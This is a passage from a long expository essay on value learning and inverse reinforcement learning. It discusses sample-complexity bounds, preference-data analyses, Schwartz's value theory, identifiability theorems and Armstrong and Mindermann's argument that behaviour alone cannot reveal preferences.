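| 10 | 0.99 | 120 million | 108 million |
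| 1,000 | 0.99 | 21 billion | 191 million |

The last column assumes that the learner's only errors come from limited data, and that it knows whether each feature is good or bad. Without that knowledge, the totals rise by about 12% at most. Syed and Schapire believe their better figure for demonstrations also holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If so, a hundredfold increase in the number of values less than doubles the amount of evidence that is sufficient, and the factor of 177 no longer applies.

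Both theorems guarantee that the learner will perform about as well as the expert, but not that it will find the expert's weights. In the driving experiment's "nice" style, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the learner gave them almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. That did little harm on a road where both driver and learner spent about 60% of their time in the right lane. If roadworks closed the right lane, the driver would move to the middle, but the learner's weights would barely favour the middle over the left. Recovery, which includes serving people in new situations, therefore needs more than these formulas guarantee.

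*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) constructs a family of problems with n states in which any method needs evidence that grows at least in proportion to n log n. The learner is then like the spy with the codebook, who has to learn each entry separately. By contrast, Abbeel and Ng's formula, which applies when rewards depend on features, does not include the number of states. One of their experiments used a grid of 16,384 cells whose rewards depended on 64 features. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, and needed even fewer when it was told in advance which features mattered. Values do need some compression before a machine can learn them, as Zarncke says, but it matters more that the same values apply across many situations than that there are only ten of them.

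### Few dimensions and short descriptions

All these formulas assume that the learner can already recognise the features, which was the main objection in the comments on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. One reader had offered further support for the essay by pointing out that language models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing bad code, may also give false medical advice and praise Hitler, and that one or a few directions in their internal activity often control the whole change. Another reader replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant". Sending an alien a single number couldn't explain elephants to it, because the number means something only to a mind that already knows what elephants are.

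The first reader accepted this but pointed out that the rest of the concept must be somewhere in the model's weights. A model with eight billion parameters stores everything it has learned in about eight gigabytes, so a decent approximation of goodness can't take up more than that. The reply in the essay was similar, that each dimension may need a long description but not an arbitrarily long one.

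Both sides seem right, because they are measuring different things. The number of dimensions determines how much a learner has to find out once it has the concepts, and the length of the description determines how much evidence it needs to acquire those concepts. A learner that knows what freedom and cohesion are can immediately start asking about Aster's exchange rate. One that has never encountered a society must first learn what counts as freedom, and votes on conscription would teach it little about that, however many it saw. In the experiments in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, AI agents chose among actions described in words and received rewards that reflected people's judgements of those actions. Representing the world in a more human-like way helped the agents learn ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

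The evolutionary half of the argument is weaker. A comment under *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* summarises an earlier version: because the genome is small, whatever generates human values is no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector, apart from what people can learn from their environment. That exception is important because, as one of Zarncke's critics notes, a brain with simple built-in rewards can still acquire complicated values from a complicated life. The same critic suspects that the genetic bottleneck may be unnecessary, because any effective learning system already favours simple solutions.

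### How many components preference data contain

Zarncke also cites evidence from chatbot training data in which a person or an AI model picks the better of two responses. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 550,000 such comparisons, some by people and some by GPT models. A language model turned each response into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the researchers subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

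Some of the directions correspond to recognisable tastes. One was best at predicting judgements of both humour and user-friendliness, and another was best for storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 directions and found most of the best performers among the first 40. They also used five examples of a particular kind of preference to weight the directions, which gave 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for a single fixed score. Using more than 100 directions brought no further gain.

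A control experiment weakens this evidence for few dimensions. With 100 random directions in place of the principal ones, the same procedure reached 85%, so about 70% of the gain came from letting the weights vary and not from finding the right directions, though in a larger model the better of two random sets provided only about a third of the gain. Principal component analysis also ranks directions by how much responses differ along them, not by how much people care about those differences. Few responses in an ordinary dataset help someone poison a neighbour, so whether a response does this might rank low even though nearly everyone would consider it decisive.

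*LoRe* (2025) provides a more direct test by using differences between people. It assumes that every user's preferences are a mixture of a few shared reward functions, so only the mixing weights have to be learned for a new user. The paper tests this on PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. After learning the shared functions from 643 users, the system used about four comparisons from each of another 643 to predict their other choices with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for a single model for everyone. Among 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, the advantage was much smaller, 66.7% to 64.3%, even with 50 examples from each new worker.

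Four comparisons would be far too few to find 23 weights from scratch, so the preferences of the PRISM users must have much in common. But the system still got 29% of the choices wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of those errors may reflect dimensions that the mixture lacks, and others may be choices that the same person would make differently the next day. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that might help separate the two. It collects people's reasons in their own words, uses language models to condense them into a small set of named dimensions, each with a low and a high end, and fits preferences within that set. People can then inspect the dimensions and object if something they care about is missing.

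Zarncke proposes a test of the idea. If human values have about ten dimensions, a learner's predictions should improve quickly at first and level off after about 150 comparisons. Levelling off would not be conclusive, because it would also happen if the remaining choices were random. For users new to *LoRe*, accuracy was still rising at the largest number of examples tested.

### Schwartz's circle

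Psychologists have found structure in human values. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, arranged in a circle so that compatible ones are neighbours and conflicting ones face each other. In order around the circle, they are conformity and tradition (which share a sector), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. One dimension of the circle runs from preserving things as they are to openness to change, and the other from advancing oneself to caring about others. In a 1994 article, Schwartz summarised evidence for the theory from 97 samples in 44 countries.

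If the circle is right, knowing what someone values most reveals a lot about how they rank the rest. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) work out the ranking that the theory predicts from a person's top value. Someone who puts stimulation first should put hedonism and self-direction next, and conformity, tradition and security last. Ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but the theory predicts only ten patterns, each with some ties. The predicted rankings for conformity and stimulation are almost opposite, with a correlation of −0.94, while those for conformity and benevolence correlate at 0.76.

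These correlations follow from the geometry of the circle, and real people fit it more loosely. Witte and colleagues used answers to a 21-item questionnaire from two rounds of the European Social Survey, and assigned a person to a type if their answers correlated with its predicted ranking at 0.50 or more. At 0.50, the ranking accounts for only a quarter of the variation in that person's answers. Like Schwartz, they subtracted each person's average rating from their answers, because people who rate everything highly would otherwise seem to value everything. After this step a person's scores must balance out, which by itself lowers the correlations between values. With ten equally variable scores, the average correlation would be −0.11 even if the values were unrelated.

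A learner can use the circle to predict where people will face hard choices, but not how they will make them. Two people may both put security first and stimulation last, yet one might take a dangerous job for an extra £5,000 a year while the other would want £50,000. The learner would have to ask them about jobs and money, and could at most use the circle to make a first guess.

### Values without a single rate

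Seven questions can determine a weight only if there is a single weight to find. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some pairs of options are related in a way that rules this out. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to be the more creative artist, and a slight improvement in one of them would not change that, just as it would not settle a choice between political freedom and material security. Chang argues that the two artists can still be compared. Mozart is certainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, and we can imagine that sculptor improving in tiny steps until he equals Michelangelo. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and Chang calls them "on a par".

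The tiny steps are questionable, since similar reasoning would prove that removing grains of sand one by one never destroys a heap. Others, such as John Broome, think it is vague which option is better. A learner doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on each account people hesitate over a range of options, and a small improvement doesn't end their hesitation.

A range of exchange rates reproduces this behaviour. Suppose again that Aster's people are undecided only about offers of between 2.5 and 4 units of cohesion for a unit of freedom. They can't decide between no law and a law offering 3. Raising the offer to 3.2 improves the law, but they still can't decide. A learner that mistook their indecision for indifference would conclude that the rate was exactly 3 and wrongly expect the improved law to pass. Methods like the one in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated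 Features* (2025) run this risk, because people may answer that two states are equivalent and the learner treats that answer as halfway between preferring one and preferring the other. Asking about a slightly better offer would distinguish indecision from indifference. Finding both ends of each range would take about twice as many questions as finding a single weight, or 322 for the shopper with 24 criteria.

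People seem unwilling to trade some values for any amount of something else. Heylighen calls values absolute when they make an option always obligatory or always forbidden, such as that parents should care for their children and never sexually abuse them. People can object even to considering a trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two children who needed the transplant, they thought better of him for deliberating longer.

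A learner could treat a taboo as a veto, which rules out options before any weighing and takes far less evidence to learn than a precise rate. But hospitals have budgets, and their spending implies some price for a life even if nobody will state it. In a 2003 article, Tetlock reported that people often go along with a taboo trade when someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. A learner would infer a finite price from hospital accounts alone, but if it only interviewed the public, it would infer that no price was high enough. With both kinds of evidence, it could learn that people accept certain trades as long as nobody describes them as trades, though whether it should describe them that way is a separate question.

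The learner can still recover a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Suppose Aster can keep things as they are or pass one of three laws. Each law reduces freedom by one unit, and they add five, three and one units of cohesion respectively. The learner can rank the laws against each other without knowing any rate of exchange between freedom and cohesion. It has also learned that Aster prefers the first law to no law, and no law to the last. This settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the comparison between the middle law and no law. If all three laws are available, the learner can confidently recommend the first. If only the middle one is available, it can report that Aster's values do not determine the choice.

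## What observed choices can and cannot reveal

A learner could find a shopper's weights in 161 questions because it knew that the shopper always picked the product they valued more. Premise 3 of the case against recovery is that behaviour leaves exchange rates open. This can happen when the learner doesn't know the units of a person's values, has seen the person in too few kinds of situation, or doesn't know how well the person turns values into actions. Not knowing the units is mostly harmless, and observing the person in more kinds of situation can supply much of what a single situation leaves out. Not knowing how well people choose is a more serious problem, but it has nothing to do with how arbitrary their values are.

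### The choice of units

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for being in four different states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplication keeps the plans in the same order. Adding 1 to the reward in every period, with a discount factor of 0.9, adds 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 to the total for every plan, so the gaps between plans stay the same. (This assumes that no plan can end the process early, since such a plan would collect the extra reward fewer times.)

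A learner can use any scale for the strength of a person's preferences, much as a meteorologist can use Celsius or Fahrenheit. The choice doesn't affect predicting or serving one person, but it matters when a system has to weigh people's preferences against each other. If Aster votes against a law and Birch votes for it, their votes alone can't show which of them cares more about it.

### What one environment leaves open

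Suppose that a traveller can take a slow bus or pay $10 extra for a train that arrives half an hour earlier, and always takes the train. If an hour is worth v dollars to them, then

v × 0.5 ≥ 10,

so v is at least 20. It could be 25 or 500. A thousand more trips would not help, because every trip poses the same question. In another town the train costs $20 extra and also saves half an hour, and there the traveller takes the bus. This gives

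v × 0.5 ≤ 20,

so an hour is worth between $20 and $40. A third town, where the train cost $15 extra, would halve the range again.

The calculation assumes that bus and train differ only in price and time. If both run through the same tunnel, we can't learn from the traveller's choices how much they would pay for a view. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Even unlimited feedback from one environment doesn't fully determine the reward function if another environment involves a trade-off that the first one lacks. A learner could misjudge the value of a view by any amount and still fit every choice the traveller makes between this bus and train.

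Ng and Russell worked out what one environment does reveal when they introduced IRL. As Amin and Singh restate their theorem, a policy is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a. The part (I − βP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of where the agent goes next if it follows its policy or takes action a instead. So the condition is that in every state, the agent's own action leads to a future at least as good as any alternative would. Each of these inequalities rules out some reward functions, as the traveller's train ticket ruled out values below $20, but infinitely many usually remain. One of them is always zero for everything, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

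Much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether people choose something because they enjoy it now or because of what they expect to gain later. Suppose a school-leaver prefers studying to working by 4 units in total, and counts later rewards at 0.9 of their value. They may enjoy studying 4 units more than working and not mind which job they get afterwards. They would make the same choice if they enjoyed studying 5 units less than working but valued the job that a degree leads to 10 units more than the alternative, since −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.

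Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits such behaviour. Their agent chooses noisily, but takes better actions more often, so the probabilities show how strong its preferences are. The reward for action a in state s is

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β × (average v of the next state)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes the action, λ measures how noisy its choices are, and v(s) is the value it attaches to being in state s, including everything it expects afterwards. An observer who knows π can still fill in any values for v, and each set gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain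 free.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this limit comes from the model itself, so no better estimation method could remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and notes that rewards in situations the agent never reaches could take any value.

Economists who have data from only one environment often rely on assumptions to predict behaviour in others. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so past purchases are a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most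 people better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on the model of how people buy cars as well as on the data.

### Varying the environment

Observing choices in a second environment can separate the two explanations of the school-leaver's choice. If a degree made no difference to which job they got, someone who enjoyed studying would still prefer it by 4 units, while someone who wanted the job would prefer working by 5. Observing a less patient person with the same tastes could also separate the explanations. If that person counted later rewards at only half their value, they would still prefer studying by 4 units under the first explanation but would have no preference under the second.

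Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the rewards up to a constant added everywhere. The two must differ in such a way that no other error in the rewards fits the behaviour in both. In the example with 100 states, the learner has 400 equations for 200 unknown values of v (100 for each environment), so two environments will typically be enough. But the learner must already know where each action leads, how much the agent discounts the future and how noisy its choices are. The rewards must also be the same in both environments.

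The environments also have to differ enough. If the only change were that 1% of degrees failed to lead to the better job, the school-leaver who wanted the job would prefer studying by 3.91 units instead of 4. With λ = 1, they would choose to study 98.0% of the time instead of 98.2%. A learner that missed this difference would infer that the job was worth nothing to the school-leaver.

Amin and Singh need more environments because their agent always takes the best action, so its choices show which option is better but not by how much. They imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to be in. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between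 the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent finds the two almost equally attractive.

With 1,000 states, this takes ten rounds to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to place the others to within 1% of the distance between best and worst. In general, the number of environments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. But each environment shows what the agent would do in every state, so the 27 rounds involve about 9,000 useful choices. And nobody could offer the people of Aster a gamble between the best and worst societies imaginable.

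A more realistic experimenter can only put up walls in a maze. In one of Amin and Singh's simulations, a 10-by-10 maze had one square worth 10 to the agent and five worth 1. Even with the best single maze and the best settings they tried, the estimate for at least one square was wrong by more than 5 on average. The agent might cross a small prize on its way to the big one, and the experimenter couldn't tell from that route whether it valued the small one. The experimenter could find out by moving the walls so that the agent had to make a detour to reach the small prize. For an experimenter with a limited set of mazes, Amin and Singh prove that always picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

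Choosing environments well can matter more than collecting data in them. Larian and colleagues compared a teacher that selected informative environments with one that spread the same amount of feedback at random. They generated 50 grid worlds that shared a reward function and kept ten for testing. The selective teacher needed an average of four to seven grid worlds, depending on the kind of feedback, and the rewards its learner inferred led to perfect behaviour in the ten test worlds. The random teacher's learner did worse with every kind of feedback. However, the selective teacher already knew the true rewards, and a learner trying to discover someone's values would not.

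### What people cannot choose

Some values remain hidden however many environments the learner sees. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this happens when part of the situation changes independently of what the agent does, as the weather does. The traveller may love sunshine or hate it, but their choice of ticket need not reveal which, because no ticket changes the weather. The paper also gives a test of the condition for two environments that a computer can easily run. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and five actions, the test showed that the rewards could be recovered every time.

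This often does no harm to predictions. In one simulation, wind pushed an agent around a grid. Observing agents under four wind patterns left the rewards uncertain, but it was enough to work out the best behaviour under new patterns. The gap matters more when a machine is meant to serve someone. If a machine learned to control the weather, serving the traveller well would depend on whether they liked sunshine, and a lifetime of observing their ticket purchases might not reveal that.

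Restricting the possible values can also make them identifiable from behaviour. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm whose productivity rose and fell for reasons outside its control, and could not recover its rewards from its behaviour in two environments. When they assumed that the rewards depended only on sales, capital and investment, two environments were enough to identify them exactly. This result depended heavily on the assumption, so a learner would need some separate reason to believe it.

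Asking people questions is another way to avoid the impossibility result, which concerns only what people do. A traveller who can't choose the weather can still say whether they would prefer a sunny journey or a rainy one. Larian and colleagues find that with unlimited data, comparisons between two courses of action narrow down the rewards more than demonstrations do. A demonstration shows only that the chosen course is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank two courses that nobody would choose. With only five pieces of feedback, however, demonstrations were more informative because each one rules out many alternatives at once.

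### When the learner does not know how well people choose

All these methods assume that the learner knows how the agent gets from rewards to actions. Suppose the traveller takes the $10 train only 73% of the time, and their choices follow the noisy rule with λ = $5. The train must then be worth $5 more to them than it costs, so they value an hour at $30. If λ is $10, the same behaviour means they value an hour at $40. The estimate also depends on their beliefs. If they refused the $20 train because they thought it would save only ten minutes, they could value an hour at as much as $120. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem, and treats an agent's model of the world as something that behaviour only partly reveals.

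Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that is given a person's policy, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every situation. The learner has no information about the person's planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

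The proof is short. We can define a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Paired with any reward function, this planner fits everything the person does.

If the traveller only decides whether to take the train in each of the two towns, there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners assign it the policy that the traveller follows. Suppose a learner starts out thinking every planner is equally likely, whatever the traveller's values. Seeing the traveller's policy then rules out three quarters of the planners for every reward function, so the learner finds out nothing about which reward function is right.

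Armstrong and Mindermann describe several pairs that would fit anyone's behaviour. The following examples apply them to a traveller who really values an hour at $30.

| How the traveller chooses | What the traveller values | What a machine serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | $30 for each hour saved, minus the money spent | Buy the train ticket when half an hour costs less than $15 |
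| Follows fixed habits, whatever the rewards | Nothing | Have no reason to do one thing rather than another |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what they already do | Keep them doing it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Doing anything except what they already do | Stop them doing it |
| Always takes the worst option | Money spent, minus $30 for each hour saved | Make them late and poor |

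The last row reverses both the values and the planner in the first row. Someone who wants to waste time and money, but always does the opposite of what they want, will buy the same tickets as someone who wants to save both and acts on it. Data from more towns can't distinguish between them, because they would buy the same tickets for every town.

This reversal also explains why, when the planner is unknown, no plan the machine follows is sure to avoid a bad outcome. Suppose the best plan available is worth 10 to the traveller and the worst −10. A plan worth x falls short of the best by 10 − x. If the traveller's values are really the reverse, the same plan is worth −x and falls short by 10 + x. The two shortfalls add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall is therefore at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function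 that fits the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann credit this bound to a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for machines that receive corrupted rewards. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one referee saw little new in applying the bound to human preferences and recommended putting more weight on the argument about simplicity. The bound also concerns only the worst case, so it does not show that the reversed values are at all likely.

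The theorem applies just as well to very simple values. If Aster cared only about freedom and always voted for more of it, a learner that knew nothing about planners could still conclude that Aster hated freedom and always voted against its own wishes. But if the learner knew that an agent always chose the best option by its own values, it could learn even 5,000 unrelated, arbitrary values one at a time from enough varied choices. So the theorem does support premise 3, but not because values are arbitrary, and a sceptic who relies on it must also accept that nobody could work out what an animal wanted even if it wanted only one thing.

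### Why simplicity does not settle it

The reversed traveller seems needlessly complicated, and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. That program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the person's policy alone, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy.

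The theory that the traveller has fixed habits and no values comes very close to this minimum. If the shortest description of everything the traveller would ever do takes a million bits, this theory takes a million bits plus a short instruction to follow the description and value nothing. The account most people would give has to describe the same behaviour and also separate what the traveller wanted from their mistakes. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect was for each person and product, including why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

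The argument's weak point is that this extra information may not make the program longer. If the traveller's brain contains something like wants and an imperfect process for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both. The sensible account would then be about as short as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is longer. They point out, as part of their evidence, that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for separating people's wants from their mistakes, but they call this indicative, not a proof. A NeurIPS referee thought the central claim was probably true but needed more rigorous support, and found the explanation more convincing after the authors replied.

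Reversing the values raises a problem even if the conjecture is false, because the reversed account needs only two extra minus signs. If those signs took ten bits, a learner that halved a theory's probability for each extra bit would consider the reversed account about a thousand times less likely than the original. But in a programming language where avoiding things was more basic than seeking them, the reversed account could be shorter. The proof requires a "reasonable" language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable", and the traveller's behaviour can't show which language the learner should use.

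Physicists seldom have to worry about choosing between theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. But a machine that serves a person's values could do opposite things depending on which theory of those values it accepts, even if both theories predict the person's behaviour equally well.

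### Assumptions that people share

People choose between competing explanations of each other's behaviour every day. When someone opens an umbrella in the rain, nobody concludes that the person wants to get wet and always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, since observation alone could not lead them to agree so much about what others want. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them would let a machine infer the rest.

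A learner can get useful information from choices with quite weak assumptions. Suppose it assumes only that the traveller likes saving both time and money, chooses the option that seems better to them, and is never off by more than 20% when judging how much time a train saves. Half an hour might then seem to the traveller like anything from 24 to 36 minutes. If they pay $10 to save what seems like at most 36 minutes, an hour is worth at least about $17 to them. If they refuse to pay $20 to save what seems like at least 24 minutes, an hour is worth no more than $50 to them. This range is wider than $20 to $40, but it is still useful, and the learner did not need to know the value of an hour in advance. This answers the worry that designers could give a machine a head start only if they already knew what it was supposed to find out.

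Knowing about people's mistakes can also make their behaviour more informative. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews research in which a model of people's systematic errors estimated their rewards better than a model that assumed they were perfectly rational. The learner still needs the right model. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. A machine might infer that drinking coffee is a mistake, because the person would rather not need it. It might also infer that avoiding heroin is a mistake, because anyone who tried the drug would act as if they wanted more. Almost everyone would reject the second conclusion, but it follows from the assumption that people want whatever they would pursue after trying it once.

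People do not always share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake therefore vary with their culture and with what they have just heard, which is something like arbitrariness. But they disagree over a fairly narrow range of cases, and people who argue about whether a gambler was irrational still agree that the gambler wanted to win.

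### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. Donald Davidson, in his 1973 essay *Radical Interpretation*, pointed out that an interpreter can't work out what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. If a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "rabbit", or it might mean "teapot" and the speaker might have very strange beliefs. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly right. He thought this was a condition of treating someone as having beliefs at all.

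If Davidson is right, most of the strange travellers are not serious possibilities, because wanting something partly means tending to pursue it. Someone who has avoided wasting money all their life, in every situation, does not secretly want to waste it. On this view, many of the ways to fill in the theorem's formula do not describe a person's values. This seems a good reply to the reversed traveller, but it does not help with the coffee case, since people can want to give something up and keep failing.

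In his 1974 essay "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out Karl's beliefs and desires. Lewis used several principles. One was to assume that Karl has the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life so far. Another was to assume that they give him good reasons for what he does.

These two principles can conflict. Suppose a researcher from Birch studies Aster's vote against national service. If she assumes that people in Aster want roughly what she would want, she will assign them an exchange rate near one to one and conclude that their vote was a mistake. If she assumes that they had good reasons for their vote, she will conclude that they put more weight on freedom than she does. The second reading is correct, but a researcher who always reasoned this way would conclude that everyone who buys a lottery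 ticket has a good reason to. Lewis's principle does require her to consider Aster's history, so she might ask whether living through the same events would lead people to care more about freedom.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is to treat something as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour. *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences has a purpose other than prediction. An observer can test the intentional stance by checking its predictions. But two theories that differ only in which actions they count as mistakes make the same predictions, so checking those predictions cannot show which theory is right.

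### Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour

A learner could also look at how people reach their decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want him to win because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her choice fits both explanations, but her reasoning would show which was right.

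To use those steps, the learner would have to know which activity in Alice's brain represented her chance of winning. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would only if there were also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Such a rule would rest on assumptions, but they could be about how brains work in general. Researchers could check them on many people in simple situations, such as hungry people choosing food. This seems much easier than making separate assumptions about each of Alice's decisions.

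What people say is useful in a similar way. A smoker who says "I wish I could quit" gives a learner a reason to treat the next cigarette as a mistake. Speech is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too, since someone with reversed values might lie about them consistently. The learner therefore has to assume that people usually tell the truth about their values, but it can apply that one assumption to a very large number of statements.

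Experiments can reveal some biases that watching does not. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone choosing among options with uncertain rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. A gambler who remembers a third of their losses as wins will treat a machine that pays out 40% of the time exactly as an unbiased gambler would treat one that pays out 60% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.6 / 3 = 0.6. Someone who sees only which machines the gambler plays can do no better than guess whether they are biased. (Someone who also knew how often each machine paid out would have a better chance.)

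An experimenter who can make a machine lose several times in a row may be able to tell whether a gambler has confirmation bias. An unbiased gambler will move to another machine, while one with confirmation bias, who ignores losses on a machine they already trust, will keep playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can be as accurate as the experimenter wants if the gambler is confident enough at the start. The test can fail for other biases, because a gambler who notices every loss but overlooks some wins will react to a run of losses just as an unbiased gambler would. The proof also assumes that the experimenter knows everything else about how the gambler makes decisions, so it shows that experiments can reduce the assumptions a learner needs but not that they can replace them all.

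### When the environment changes the values

The results about varied environments also assume that the agent has the same values in each. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. observe agents with the same reward function in different environments, and Amin and Singh observe one agent whose rewards never change. This assumption is reasonable for a robot in a maze, but people's surroundings can affect what they care about.

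Suppose the second town is busy and makes the traveller more hurried. An hour might be worth $22 to them in the first town and $38 in the second. They would still pay $10 for half an hour in the first and refuse to pay $20 in the second, and both values fall between $20 and $40, so the learner would have no reason to suspect a problem. If it then saw them pay $18 for half an hour in the second town, it would conclude that an hour was always worth at least $36. Back in the first town, it might spend $17 of their money to save half an hour that was worth only $11 to them.

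If the second town made the traveller calmer instead, even the original range could be wrong. An hour might be worth $60 to them in the first town and $15 in the second. These values fit both choices, but neither is between $20 and $40.

Sometimes the learner could notice a problem because the choices would conflict. If the traveller paid $15 for half an hour in one town and refused to pay $8 in the other, no single value of an hour could explain both choices. But a mistake or a false belief could cause the same conflict, and the traveller's values could change without causing one. A better check is to vary the price within each town, where the pace of life stays the same. The learner could then estimate the value of an hour separately for each town and find that it was $22 in one and $38 in the other. To predict the value in a third town, the learner would have to find out what caused the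 difference between the first two.

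## Values derived from other values

The traveller may value an hour more in the second town because they lose work if they are late there. In that case they want the same things in both towns, and only the consequences of being late differ. Given this information, a learner could use how employers in a third town treat latecomers to predict how much the traveller would value an hour there.

### The value generalization problem

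People have many values that their behaviour never reveals. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so nobody could have learned this by watching him. The value generalization problem, as he calls it, is to predict such values from the few that people do reveal. The problem gets harder as machines become more powerful. A program that picks the next song only has to predict its user's taste in music, but one that could cause new kinds of catastrophe would have to predict what people would think of events that have never happened.

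Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard by looking at people with similar tastes. De Font-Reaulx expects this approach to do badly when a value depends on someone's personal circumstances, and to fail when there are no precedents. People can often predict what someone wants without precedents. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

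The scorpion is a slightly unfair example, since a machine could learn from other people's reactions that hardly anyone wants one. A venomous spider discovered this morning would be a better test, and most of us would still correctly predict the cousin's reaction. But both examples only test whether we can predict if the cousin would object. Predicting how much the cousin would pay to have the animal removed is much harder, because it requires knowing how the cousin weighs money against other things they value.

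### How one value produces another

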